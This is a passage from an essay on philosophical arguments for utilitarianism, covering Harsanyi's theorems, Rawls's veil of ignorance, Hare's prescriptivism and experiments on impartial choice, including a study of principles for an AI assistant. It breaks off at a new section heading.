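In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), Harsanyi introduced an observer who ranks societies without knowing who she will be, and who has an equal chance of being each person. He explained in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that she would also take on the tastes and attitudes of whoever she became, so she should judge a monk's life by the monk's tastes, not her own.

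If there are *n* people, she has a probability of 1/*n* of being each of them. Her expected utility is

(1/*n*) × (the first person's utility + the second person's utility + … + the *n*th person's utility),

which is the average utility in that society. A rational observer maximizes expected utility, so she prefers the society with the highest average. Harsanyi took her ranking to be the moral one. For a fixed number of people, the highest average is also the highest total, though the two can differ when numbers vary.

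Consider two policies in a society of two people.

| Policy | First person | Second person | Average | Lowest | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 100 | 55 | 10 | 13.2 |
| Y | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 14.1 |

Harsanyi's observer chooses X. John Rawls's rule of favouring the worst off selects Y, as does adding the square roots of the numbers, which gives more weight to gains for people who have less.

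If the numbers are the observer's utilities in the technical sense, they already include her attitude to risk. If the outcomes have utilities of 10, 100, 40 and 60 for her, she prefers an even chance of 10 or 100 to an even chance of 40 or 60. Many people would say that they would choose Y in her position to avoid the risk of ending up with 10, but they must be thinking of the numbers as something else, such as income or happiness.

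The observer must also put everyone's utilities on one scale. She might know how a monk ranks the lives open to him and how a pianist ranks hers, but she cannot tell from these rankings whether it is better to be a contented monk or a frustrated pianist. Mongin argues in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that the ordinary utilitarian formula requires all observers to make these comparisons in the same way, and that Harsanyi did not defend this assumption. If another observer thought that the second person's utilities should count for half as much, X would score 10 + 50 = 60 and Y would score 40 + 30 = 70. The two observers would disagree about X and Y even though both were impartial and rational.

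### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 result does not require anyone to imagine being someone else. It has three premises:

1. Each individual's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Society's ranking of prospects satisfies them too. By society's ranking, Harsanyi meant one person's judgments about what is best for society, not the result of a vote.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent between them. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

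The theorem is that social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that uses hardly any mathematics. Suppose society consists of Ruth and Sam, whose utilities range from 0 to 1. Let (*a*, *b*) be an outcome in which Ruth has utility *a* and Sam has utility *b*, and let (0, 0) have a social utility of 0.

1. Compare two coin tosses. One leads to (*a*, *b*) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, and the other leads to (*a*, 0) on heads and (0, *b*) on tails. Ruth has an even chance of *a* or 0 with either coin, and Sam has an even chance of *b* or 0, so both are indifferent. By Pareto indifference, society is too. The social utility of (*a*, *b*) therefore equals the social utility of (*a*, 0) plus that of (0, *b*).
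2. Compare (*a*, 0) for certain with a gamble that leads to (1, 0) with probability *a* and to (0, 0) otherwise. Ruth is indifferent, because this is how we defined her utility, and Sam gets 0 whatever happens. So the social utility of (*a*, 0) is *a* times the social utility of (1, 0). Call the social utility of (1, 0) Ruth's weight.
3. By the same reasoning, the social utility of (0, *b*) is *b* times Sam's weight, which is the social utility of (0, 1).
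4. So the social utility of (*a*, *b*) is (Ruth's weight × *a*) + (Sam's weight × *b*).

This proof assumes that any outcome for Ruth can occur together with any outcome for Sam. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof relied on this assumption, but he did not state it until 1992. *Measure of Morality* (2025) lists it as a separate condition. Mathematicians have also proved the theorem without it, although the weights may then not be unique. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes a mistake in Harsanyi's original proof and supplies a self-contained replacement.

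Pareto indifference allows a person's weight to be zero or negative. If Sam's weight were negative, society would count Sam's gains as losses. Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights requires a further postulate. The usual one is strong Pareto, which adds that a prospect is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

The result does not seem to require that the premises hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if society violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its ranking is still close to a weighted sum. Economists have also relaxed the assumption that preferences are complete, since people may be unable to compare some prospects. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon studied how to combine such incomplete preferences, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes rules that respect some kinds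 of unanimity that theirs do not.

A more serious limitation is that people have to agree about the probabilities. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each is sure he will win, but their unanimity hardly shows that the duel is a good idea. *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018) finds that neither of Harsanyi's theorems extends well from known risks to cases like this. The problem is less serious for idealized reasoners who share all their evidence and make no mistakes, since they would have much less reason to disagree about probabilities.

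### What equal weights require

The theorem does not imply that Ruth and Sam count equally. If we double every number on Ruth's scale and halve her weight, her contribution to the total stays the same, so we cannot tell from the weights alone whether society favours her. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

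To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which an outcome becomes neither better nor worse if people simply swap levels of well-being. Let *v* and *w* be two levels of well-being, and choose scales for Ruth and Sam with the weights built in. Since it cannot matter which of them is at which level,

Ruth's utility at *v* + Sam's utility at *w* = Ruth's utility at *w* + Sam's utility at *v*.

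Rearranging this gives

Sam's utility at *v* − Ruth's utility at *v* = Sam's utility at *w* − Ruth's utility at *w*.

The difference between their utilities is therefore the same at every level of well-being. A constant difference doesn't affect how outcomes compare, so we can use one scale for both and add their utilities without weights.

This principle assumes that we can tell when Ruth and Sam are equally well off. Some economists avoid the assumption by setting everyone's worst possible outcome at 0 and best at 1. But this gives someone whose best and worst outcomes hardly differ as much influence as someone whose best outcome is freedom and whose worst is torture. So it isn't obvious that treating people's preferences equally in this way treats the people themselves equally.

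### Diamond's fair lottery

In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to applying independence to social choices. Suppose Ruth and Sam both need a drug, there is only one dose, and their claims to it are equally good. A doctor could give it to Ruth or toss a coin. The outcome is equally good whoever gets the drug, so independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the drug to Ruth. But tossing the coin seems fairer, because it gives Sam a chance.

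Harsanyi replied in 1975 that when we act for others we should follow, "if anything, higher standards of rationality" than in our private affairs. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), Amartya Sen answered that he did not think a higher standard of rationality meant accepting the independence axiom. Sen seems right, since Diamond was asking whether a rational and fair person would accept independence.

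A better reply is that Diamond described the outcomes incompletely. Sam goes without the drug whether he loses a fair coin toss or the doctor simply picks Ruth, but only in the second case is he treated unfairly. These are different outcomes, so the coin toss can be better without violating independence.

However, if we can redescribe the outcomes in this way whenever someone violates the axiom, the axiom no longer rules anything out. The effect on Harsanyi's theorem also depends on whether the unfairness harms anyone. If it is bad for Sam, we can include it in his utility, and the theorem still applies. Borah (2020), in *Individual sense of justice and Harsanyi’s impartial observer*, takes a related approach by allowing people to care about whether a procedure is fair. But if unfairness makes an outcome worse without making it worse for anybody, society should sometimes prefer one prospect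 to another even though every individual is indifferent between them, which violates the Pareto condition.

Harsanyi's imaginary observer has no reason to want the coin toss either. Even if the doctor always gives the drug to Ruth, the observer has an even chance of getting it, because she has an even chance of being Ruth. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (2009) distinguishes the chance of being a particular person from the chances that the person then faces in life. If the observer doesn't have to treat these two kinds of chance alike, she may apply a function to each person's expected utility before adding the results. If the function is the square root, giving the drug to Ruth scores √1 + √0 = 1, and tossing the coin scores √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* similarly argues that an increase in our chance of getting something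 good often matters more to us when the chance is low.

These views also differ from utilitarianism when the options aren't tied. If the drug would do Ruth slightly more good than Sam, say 1.1 instead of 1, a utilitarian must give it to her. But if we add the square roots of each person's expected good, the coin toss still scores higher, at about 1.45 to 1.05.

### Whether utility measures well-being

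Sen and John Weymark objected to Harsanyi's argument without disputing his theorem. Utilitarians want to add up people's well-being, but Harsanyi adds up numbers that he derives from people's preferences among gambles. Those numbers rank outcomes in the same order as well-being does, but they may be spaced differently. This is easy to overlook because economists use "utility" for both a person's good and a measure of her preferences, a habit that *Lessons from economics* describes as damaging.

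Suppose the numbers for policies X and Y measure well-being, and each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. People are then cautious about risk, and value an even chance of 10 or 100 units of well-being the same as about 43 units for certain, although the average is 55. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality imply that we should add the square roots, which makes Y better. The result is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism or prioritarianism therefore depends on how utility is related to well-being.

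Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Harsanyi needs a further premise, and they suggest Bernoulli's hypothesis, which holds that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. Utility is then linear in well-being, and X is better. They concede that the hypothesis looks implausible at first, since it implies that an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing it all is as good for you as keeping what you have. But they argue that Harsanyi's premises and impartiality already require the same attitude to risk for everyone, and that risk neutrality then stands out because it is symmetrical. This argument is fairly weak, because everyone could just as well share a moderate aversion to risk.

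Greaves thinks the Sen–Weymark objection is mostly about words, and Harsanyi dismissed Sen's alternative vocabulary as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves compares the objection to asking whether a box that is "twice as big" as another needs a door twice as wide. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" might refer to their sides, their faces or their volumes, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, the early utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but perhaps nothing fixed what they meant by "twice as good". If so, Harsanyi was free to make the idea precise using gambles, just as physicists made "temperature" more precise.

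Greaves may be right about the word "well-being", but a real disagreement remains about whether we should be more cautious about inequality between people than about risks to one person. Suppose the numbers measure utility, however we define well-being, and that one coin decides who gets which position under X and another does the same under Y. Each person's expected utility is 55 with X and 50 with Y, so both would be better off with the gamble on X, and by strong Pareto it is the better prospect. But the gamble on X is certain to leave one person at 10 and the other at 100. Someone who thinks Y is better than X, whoever gets which position, thinks every possible result of the gamble on X is worse than every possible result of the gamble on Y. She has to reject either strong Pareto or expected utility theory for society.

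Someone who values equality for its own sake also has a reason to reject the first step in the proof of the aggregation theorem. If *a* and *b* are both 1, one coin toss leaves Ruth and Sam equal however it lands, while the other toss always leaves one person with everything and the other person with nothing. Each of them faces the same odds with either coin, but an egalitarian would prefer the coin that keeps them equal.

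Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve reject this kind of Pareto principle because they think we should decide as we would with full information. We know the gamble on X will produce a loser, and the loser would oppose it if she knew she would lose. A defender of Pareto can ask on whose behalf we would be refusing a gamble that both people want. This seems to be the hardest disagreement between the two sides, because one side judges the gamble by each person's chances and the other by each person's outcome.

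### Rawls's case against equal probabilities

Rawls described a similar choice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his "original position", people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are, what they own and what they want from life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that this choice represents an agreement among all members of a society, not one person's judgment.

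Rawls thought that they would adopt the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. His reasoning resembles the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is best. In the example, this rule favours Y, although Rawls compared people's income, wealth and other social goods, not their utilities.

Harsanyi's observer knows that she has an equal chance of being anyone, but Rawls denied that the people in the original position would have any basis for estimating their chances. They have no evidence about their own positions or the kind of society they live in, and he thought it would be reckless to infer equal chances from this ignorance. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* quotes his further assumptions that the chooser cares "very little, if anything" about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and that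 the alternatives might have results that "one can hardly accept".

Anyone in that situation should probably play safe. But Econlib objects that, taken literally, these assumptions describe someone buying boots for a climb, who has no use for less than a pair and sees no point in more. In the example, the first assumption would mean that people hardly care whether they have 40 or 100. If that were true, the utility scale would not give 100 and 40 such different numbers.

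Harsanyi answered that following maximin leads to bad decisions. Suppose you are offered a boring job in New York and a much better one in Chicago, which you would have to fly to. The worst result of taking the better job is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin you should take the boring one, however safe flying is. Harsanyi also thought it unjust to ignore large benefits to everyone else for the sake of a tiny benefit to the worst off. Maximin can even ignore a benefit that harms nobody. It ranks (10, 100) and (10, 50) as equally good, although the second person is better off with 100 and the first is no worse off. *Original position arguments* describes a lexical version that avoids this problem by comparing the next worst off when the worst off are equal.

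*The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* argues that people would reject Rawls's principle even without knowing their chances of being anyone. The coin tosses over X and Y suggest why they might. Both people have the same prospects, so whoever you turn out to be, you can expect 55 from X and only 50 from Y. A rule that ranks options only by their worst final result would still favor Y, against everyone's expected interest. Rawls could reply that his principle applies to people's expectations, in which case it would allow the gamble on X.

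Harsanyi can also say that he stipulated his observer's equal chances to make her give everyone's interests equal weight, rather than estimating them. This answers Rawls's complaint about missing evidence, but it makes equal probability a moral assumption that people can reject on moral grounds. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that the two men were modelling different moral ideals. Harsanyi's observer is impersonal and adds everyone's interests together, whereas Rawls wanted terms that separate people could each accept from one another. Someone who gets 10 under X might ask why she should accept so little just because a stranger gets 100, and telling her that she might have been the stranger wouldn't do much to answer her.

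*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that Harsanyi has to compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, while Rawls only has to know who is worse off than whom. If Greaves is right that "how much better" has no settled meaning, needing less information may be a practical advantage for Rawls.

### Hare's argument from moral language

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, thought he could derive utilitarianism from the meaning of moral words, without axioms about risk. According to his universal prescriptivism, moral judgments are prescriptive, so someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something thereby tells herself to do it. They are also universalizable, so she must make the same judgment about every exactly similar situation, whoever is in it. In an example from *Richard Hare*, if I say that it is wrong for you to break a promise to me, I cannot say that it would be fine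 for me to break it if our roles were reversed and everything else were the same.

Consistency like this does not yet imply utilitarianism, since a Kantian could be just as consistent. Hare's argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981) adds a claim about preferences. In one of his examples, I want to park my car where someone has left a bicycle, and its owner would prefer that I leave it alone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

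1. If I judge that I ought to move the bicycle, I must accept that someone should also move it if I were its owner, with all of the owner's preferences.
2. To judge this properly, I have to know fully what it is like to be the owner.
3. If I fully know how strongly he wants me to leave the bicycle alone, I now have an equally strong preference that people leave it alone if I am ever in his position.
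4. I now have two preferences of my own that conflict, and I can settle the conflict as I would settle any other, by going with the stronger.

If my wish to park has a strength of 5 and the owner's wish that I leave his bicycle alone has a strength of 2, I should move the bicycle. If instead three people each minded with a strength of 2, I would have to imagine being each of them, and their total of 6 would outweigh my 5. The result is preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones.

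The step from knowing about his preference to having one of my own is the most doubtful. Hare considered it a conceptual truth, because he thought that if I didn't mind what would happen to me in his position, I wouldn't have fully grasped what it is like for him. This is most plausible for pain. If I really imagine being burned, I want it not to happen to me. It is less plausible for other preferences. I may know exactly how much I would want heroin if I were addicted, and still prefer now that nobody give it to me.

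### Hare's fanatic and his two levels

Hare had earlier admitted an exception, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A fanatic, in his sense, puts an ideal above everyone's interests, including his own. His example was a Nazi so committed to killing Jews that he would want to be killed himself if he turned out to be Jewish. The Nazi universalizes consistently, and Hare accepted that argument could not refute him.

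In *Moral Thinking*, Hare applied the new step to the Nazi. If the Nazi fully imagined his victims' suffering, he would acquire preferences against it as strong as theirs, and together these would outweigh his ideal. Hare accepted that someone's ideal might in theory be strong enough to outweigh all his victims' preferences, but he did not think such people existed. If they did, a preference utilitarian would have to let the fanatic have his way, which many people would consider an objection to the theory.

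This answer depends on Hare's "conceptual truth". The encyclopedia entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* concludes that fanaticism remains possible if that claim is neither conceptual nor a truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* calls posterity "unlikely to ratify the logical validity of his theory". Hare also accepted that someone could avoid the argument without contradicting himself by making no moral judgments. Hare could recommend morality to such an amoralist only on grounds other than logic.

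Hare also had to explain why utilitarianism conflicts with so many of our moral intuitions, and he did so by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level we follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises and not killing patients, which our upbringing has made firm enough to resist temptation. At the critical level we consider everyone's preferences and work out what would be best. Hare thought we should use critical thinking to choose which simple principles to teach and to decide what to do when they conflict. He imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no bias, who could think critically all the time and would not need the simple principles. Humans need them because we are short of time and information and tend to make exceptions that suit us.

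Hare would want a well-brought-up surgeon in Transplant to be horrified at the idea of killing her patient, because being willing to reconsider her principles would make her a worse surgeon. But he would not treat her horror, or ours, as good evidence of what an archangel would conclude.

Hare gives a reasonable explanation of how a utilitarian could have our intuitions. But it doesn't show that the intuitions are mistaken, since a Kantian can agree that upbringing instils them and add that it teaches us something true. Hare's case against the intuitions therefore depends on whether his argument for utilitarianism is sound.

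### How much impartiality settles

In its weakest form, impartiality means that it never matters who is in which position. This implies that (10, 100) and (100, 10) are equally good. But adding utilities, adding their square roots and favouring the worst off all satisfy this condition, so it does not determine whether X or Y is better. Each argument for utilitarianism therefore needs a further premise.

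| Starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter who is in which position | No decision between X and Y |
| That, with expected utility theory for individuals and society, and strong Pareto | A sum of utilities, with well-being still open to either utilitarian or prioritarian measurement |
| That, with neutrality about risks to well-being | Utilitarianism |
| An observer with an equal chance of being anyone, who maximizes expected utility | Average utility, if observers compare people in the same way |
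| An observer who treats her chance of being someone differently from that person's own chances | A sum that may favour fair lotteries |
| Choice without probabilities by people who mainly want to avoid the worst | A rule that favours the worst off |
| Hare's universal prescriptions, with his claim about acquiring others' preferences | Preference utilitarianism |

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe one more route to addition, which does not use probability. In 1952, Marcus Fleming assumed that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, everyone else's level of well-being does not affect which outcome is better. With a few technical assumptions, this also implies that outcomes should be ranked by a sum. But adding the square roots of people's well-being satisfies Fleming's condition just as well as adding well-being does. His theorem and Harsanyi's therefore strongly support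 adding something up, but give weaker support for adding up well-being itself.

Harsanyi's premises also concern how good outcomes are, not which acts are right. Greaves separates utilitarianism into a theory of well-being, a rule for adding it up, and the claim that we ought to bring about the best outcome. Harsanyi's theorems support at most the rule for adding up well-being. A deontologist could accept that rule and still think the surgeon in Transplant must not operate.

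The impartial observer could rank acts or rules instead of outcomes, which might seem to close this gap. If she has an equal chance of being any of the six people, she has a five in six chance of being a patient who needs an organ, so she will probably want the surgeon to operate. A Kantian can reply that this treats the young man's refusal as one more preference to include in the average. The Kantian holds that everyone has the same right to refuse, which is also an impartial principle, and that the observer's willingness to gamble on which person she will be does not take that right away from anyone.

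## Experiments on impartial choice and moral argument

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what people would choose if they did not know who they were going to be. Both reasoned their way to an answer without testing it on other people. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, blamed the disagreement on this method, because one person thinking alone cannot easily predict how people with different lives and values would persuade each other. They put groups of students in roughly the position the two men had imagined.

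### Groups choosing a rule for incomes

Frohlich and Oppenheimer recruited groups of five at universities in Maryland, Florida, Manitoba and Warsaw. The students read about four rules for choosing between distributions of income:

- the highest average income, which stood for Harsanyi's view
- the highest minimum income, which stood for Rawls's view
- the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum
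- the highest average income with a limit on the gap between richest and poorest

A group that wanted a guaranteed minimum or a limit had to name a dollar figure. One practice problem offered four distributions of yearly household income across five income classes:

| Distribution | Low | Medium low | Medium | Medium high | High | Average, if the classes are equally large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
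| 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

The highest average selects distribution 1, the highest minimum selects distribution 4, and a guaranteed minimum of $14,000 selects distribution 3.

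In the basic version, each student passed a test on the rules and then made four choices alone. After each choice she drew a slip that put her in an income class, and she earned a dollar for every $10,000 on the slip. The group then discussed the rules for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. If everyone agreed on a rule, the experimenters used it to pick a distribution and assigned the students to classes at random. If the students did not agree, the experimenters picked the distribution at random too.

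Some groups started with a $40 credit and chose how to distribute losses from it. Some read instructions that never mentioned justice. Others earned their income by correcting spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, without knowing beforehand what the task would be.

| Version | Groups that decided | Guaranteed minimum | Highest average | Limited gap | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
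| Ordinary stakes, gains | 27 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary stakes, losses | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher stakes | 14 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No mention of justice | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Income from work | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 81 | 63 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

About 78% of these groups chose a guaranteed minimum, and only one group chose Rawls's rule. Seven more groups, all in Warsaw, failed to agree, but the experimenters there ended sessions at the first deadlock. In the transcripts, many students say that nobody should starve but that people also need a reason to work and a chance to get rich.

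Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that Harsanyi and Rawls were both wrong. The evidence against Rawls is stronger. He had considered a guaranteed minimum and rejected it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also expected the prospect of losses to make students worry more about the worst position, but none of those 16 groups chose Rawls's rule, and five chose the highest average. Rawls could answer that he was thinking about people's whole lives, whereas these students had no more than about $40 at stake.

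The result does not clearly contradict Harsanyi, because he wanted to maximize average utility, not average income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to someone's utility, her expected utility is highest with distribution 3. Students who were maximizing their expected utility might therefore have asked for a guaranteed minimum. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found no relationship between students' attitudes to risk and their support for a minimum, which counts against this explanation. But they measured those attitudes with two questions about the price of a lottery ticket, so the evidence is fairly weak.

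A guaranteed minimum is also a flexible rule. A minimum of zero selects the same distribution as maximizing the average, and the highest possible minimum selects the same one as Rawls's rule. The minimums that groups chose averaged about $11,000 in North America and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. Rawls had objected to mixed rules like this one because he did not see how people could agree on the figure. Each group agreed on a figure, but the figures varied between groups.

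Still, it is impressive that groups in such different places preferred the same kind of rule. Poland had a communist government at the time, Manitoba had a socialist one, and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States. Students' backgrounds explained only about 3% of the variation in their initial support for a guaranteed minimum. The experimenters also probably did not steer the groups towards the rule they chose, since they had expected groups to combine a minimum with a limit on the gap between rich and poor.

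Most students already preferred the rule that their group went on to choose, so discussion does not seem to have produced this agreement. Students ranked the rules before and after the group's decision, and a rule that everyone ranked first would have scored 30. The guaranteed minimum rose from 24.2 to 26.0, while Rawls's rule fell from 8.2 to 7.5.

### Judging a case after imagining a veil

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants to test whether the veil changes people's verdicts on particular cases. For the footbridge case, they first asked people to imagine having an equal chance of being any of the six people involved, which meant a five in six chance of being one of those the push would save and a one in six chance of being the man on the bridge. After saying what they would want,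 participants judged the ordinary version of the case. A control group judged only the ordinary version.

People who had first imagined the veil were more likely to approve of pushing the man. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in judgments about self-driving cars and about a medical case which, according to The Ladders, involved taking one patient off oxygen to save nine others. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) describes another of their experiments, in which participants could give a real $200 donation to an American charity, where it would cure one person of blindness, or to an Indian charity. Those who imagined the veil pictured having a one in three chance of being an American who benefited and a two in three chance of being an Indian who did. They were more likely than the control group to choose the Indian charity.

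According to Huang and colleagues, people were not just anchoring on their earlier answer, and neither thinking about probabilities nor taking other people's perspectives in general explains the effect. Greene, Huang and Bazerman later argued in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that the findings support consequentialist approaches to ethics. This goes too far, because although anyone with an equal chance of being each person will prefer to save the larger number, a Kantian can deny that this preference settles what is right, as with the surgeon in Transplant. The experiments show only that people partly carry this preference over to the ordinary case, perhaps because they don't like contradicting themselves.

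The shift does not count clearly against Rawls either, although Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2017), in *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, described their early results as contrary to his account. Somebody dies whether or not we push the man, so a rule based only on the worst outcome does not distinguish between the two choices. If we break the tie by comparing the next worst off, Rawls's rule supports pushing, as Harsanyi's does. To test Rawls against Harsanyi, experimenters need cases in which helping the worst off lowers total welfare.

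How experimenters present the veil also matters. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) used one version based on Rawls and another based on Harsanyi to study dilemmas about self-driving cars. The veil affected people's reasoning, but its effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received information. Participants were less utilitarian when personally involved.

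The veil is more straightforwardly useful when people stand to gain from a particular answer. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked whether doctors should favour younger patients when there are too few ventilators. Older participants opposed this, but supported it when they imagined not knowing their own age. The first study had 414 participants, and a replication with 1,276 found the same result. This fits Enoch's suggestion that self-interest causes some moral disagreement. Self-interest explains less of the disagreement about the footbridge case, because hardly anyone expects to be in that situation.

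### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) used a case in which helping the worst off reduces the total. Participants harvested trees in a computer task and expected a bonus for each tree. Each worked in a group of four whose other three members were really computer programs, and some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant could either help those with the poorest fields or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the richest. Participants chose between these principles either before or after learning which field they had.

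| Study | Participants recruited | What was different | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing to help the worst off in the two conditions. For example, if half the participants who knew their field made this choice, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did. The estimate of 9.3 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

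Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the effect disappeared in study 5 because people need a verbal description of a principle to reason about it morally. But participants in the other studies may also have guessed the right answer from the labels, one of which described the principle as helping "the players who are most disadvantaged". Study 5 was also fairly small, so it could have missed a modest effect.

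After the round, participants learned of a new field and chose again. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst off and would now gain by switching principles, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The veil made little difference among people who had chosen to maximize the harvest and would now gain by switching. Of those who had chosen behind it, 29% kept their principle, compared with 33% of the others. Weidinger and colleagues connect these results with Rawls's idea that people would go on endorsing their choice once the veil lifted. The second round was hypothetical, though, so it is hard to tell how much participants thought they were giving up.

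These results seem to conflict with those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer, whose students almost never chose Rawls's rule, but Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles. Someone who would like a guaranteed minimum will probably choose to help the worst off if the only alternative is to ignore them. The same person could also want to save five people instead of one, so all three groups of experiments are compatible with a mixed view that gives some weight to the total and some to the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles.

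They also asked participants why they had chosen as they did. In study 1, whether people behind the veil mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in their choices. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political orientation for no more than 2.5%. Harsanyi and Rawls both treated the choice behind the veil as a problem of self-interest under uncertainty. If people respond to the veil by thinking about fairness, neither described what people actually do there. However, participants explained themselves only after choosing, and "it was fairer" is a natural way to describe a decision to help the worst off, whatever caused it. The veil also had an effect in study 4, where nobody else could benefit, which looks more like caution than concern for others. But Weidinger and colleagues cite a study by Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst off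 when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves.

### Reading reasons and changing one's mind

Smith argued that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and the veil is only one kind of argument. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants first chose between two options in a moral dilemma. They then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and chose again. Reading the opposing reasons changed few people's decisions. People in experiments like this also tend to give higher ratings to reasons that support what they have already decided.

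People can reasonably keep their view after reading reasons against it. They may have already considered those reasons, and there are usually reasons on both sides of the dilemmas in these experiments. But if people judge reasons by whether they support a decision they have already made, two people who started on opposite sides could read the same list and both become more confident.

Thinking about reasons may also lead people away from consequentialism. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports research by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski in which asking people to think about reasons for their choices made their judgments more sensitive to moral norms, such as rules against harming people. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought about, so we cannot tell whether particular reasons caused the change. Their result and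 the footbridge experiment suggest that two exercises that sound like careful reflection can push people in opposite directions.

Moral judgments also change without much argument, though most people expect such changes to have a reason. According to *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday will probably seem inconsistent. Rehren (2020) compared people's answers at different times to dilemmas about sacrificing someone and to two moral questionnaires, and found that reasons did not easily explain the changes. Some of the change in a short experiment may therefore be ordinary fluctuation, which is why these studies need control groups.

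### From an hour to a lifetime

Frohlich and Oppenheimer list several ways their experiments fell short of the ideal. Sessions typically lasted one to two hours, the groups were small, and the participants were university students who knew their own talents and prospects. Most of Weidinger and colleagues' studies were much shorter, and the first two took about 11 minutes on average. These designs are good for measuring how ordinary people respond to a brief impartial prompt, because random assignment separates the prompt's effect from what people already believed.

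These experiments are much less informative about idealized reasoning. A participant who approves of pushing the man after imagining the veil has considered one argument, but she may not have heard the Kantian reply or asked herself whether she would also approve of the surgeon in Transplant. Her opinion might change several times if she did, and we cannot infer from the size of the first change where she would stop. *Biases in choices about fairness* (Michaelson 2015) also found that several biases in people's choices about risk affect their choices about fair distribution. An ideal reasoner would not have those biases, so she might not share the preferences that the experiments found.

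Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that what people agree on under impartial conditions has a claim to be fair, and that better experiments would bring cumulative progress in ethics. Larger groups, higher stakes and more varied participants would tell us more about what people choose. But the claim that such a choice is fair depends on a moral premise about impartiality, which someone could reject even if every group chose the same rule. Weidinger and colleagues say that evidence like theirs can inform how to choose principles for AI but cannot settle it.

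## Cases where the theories come apart

Rival moral theories agree about most everyday acts, but this is weaker evidence that they converge if they disagree about sufficiently unusual cases. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) that they do disagree about such cases.

### Two measures that almost agree

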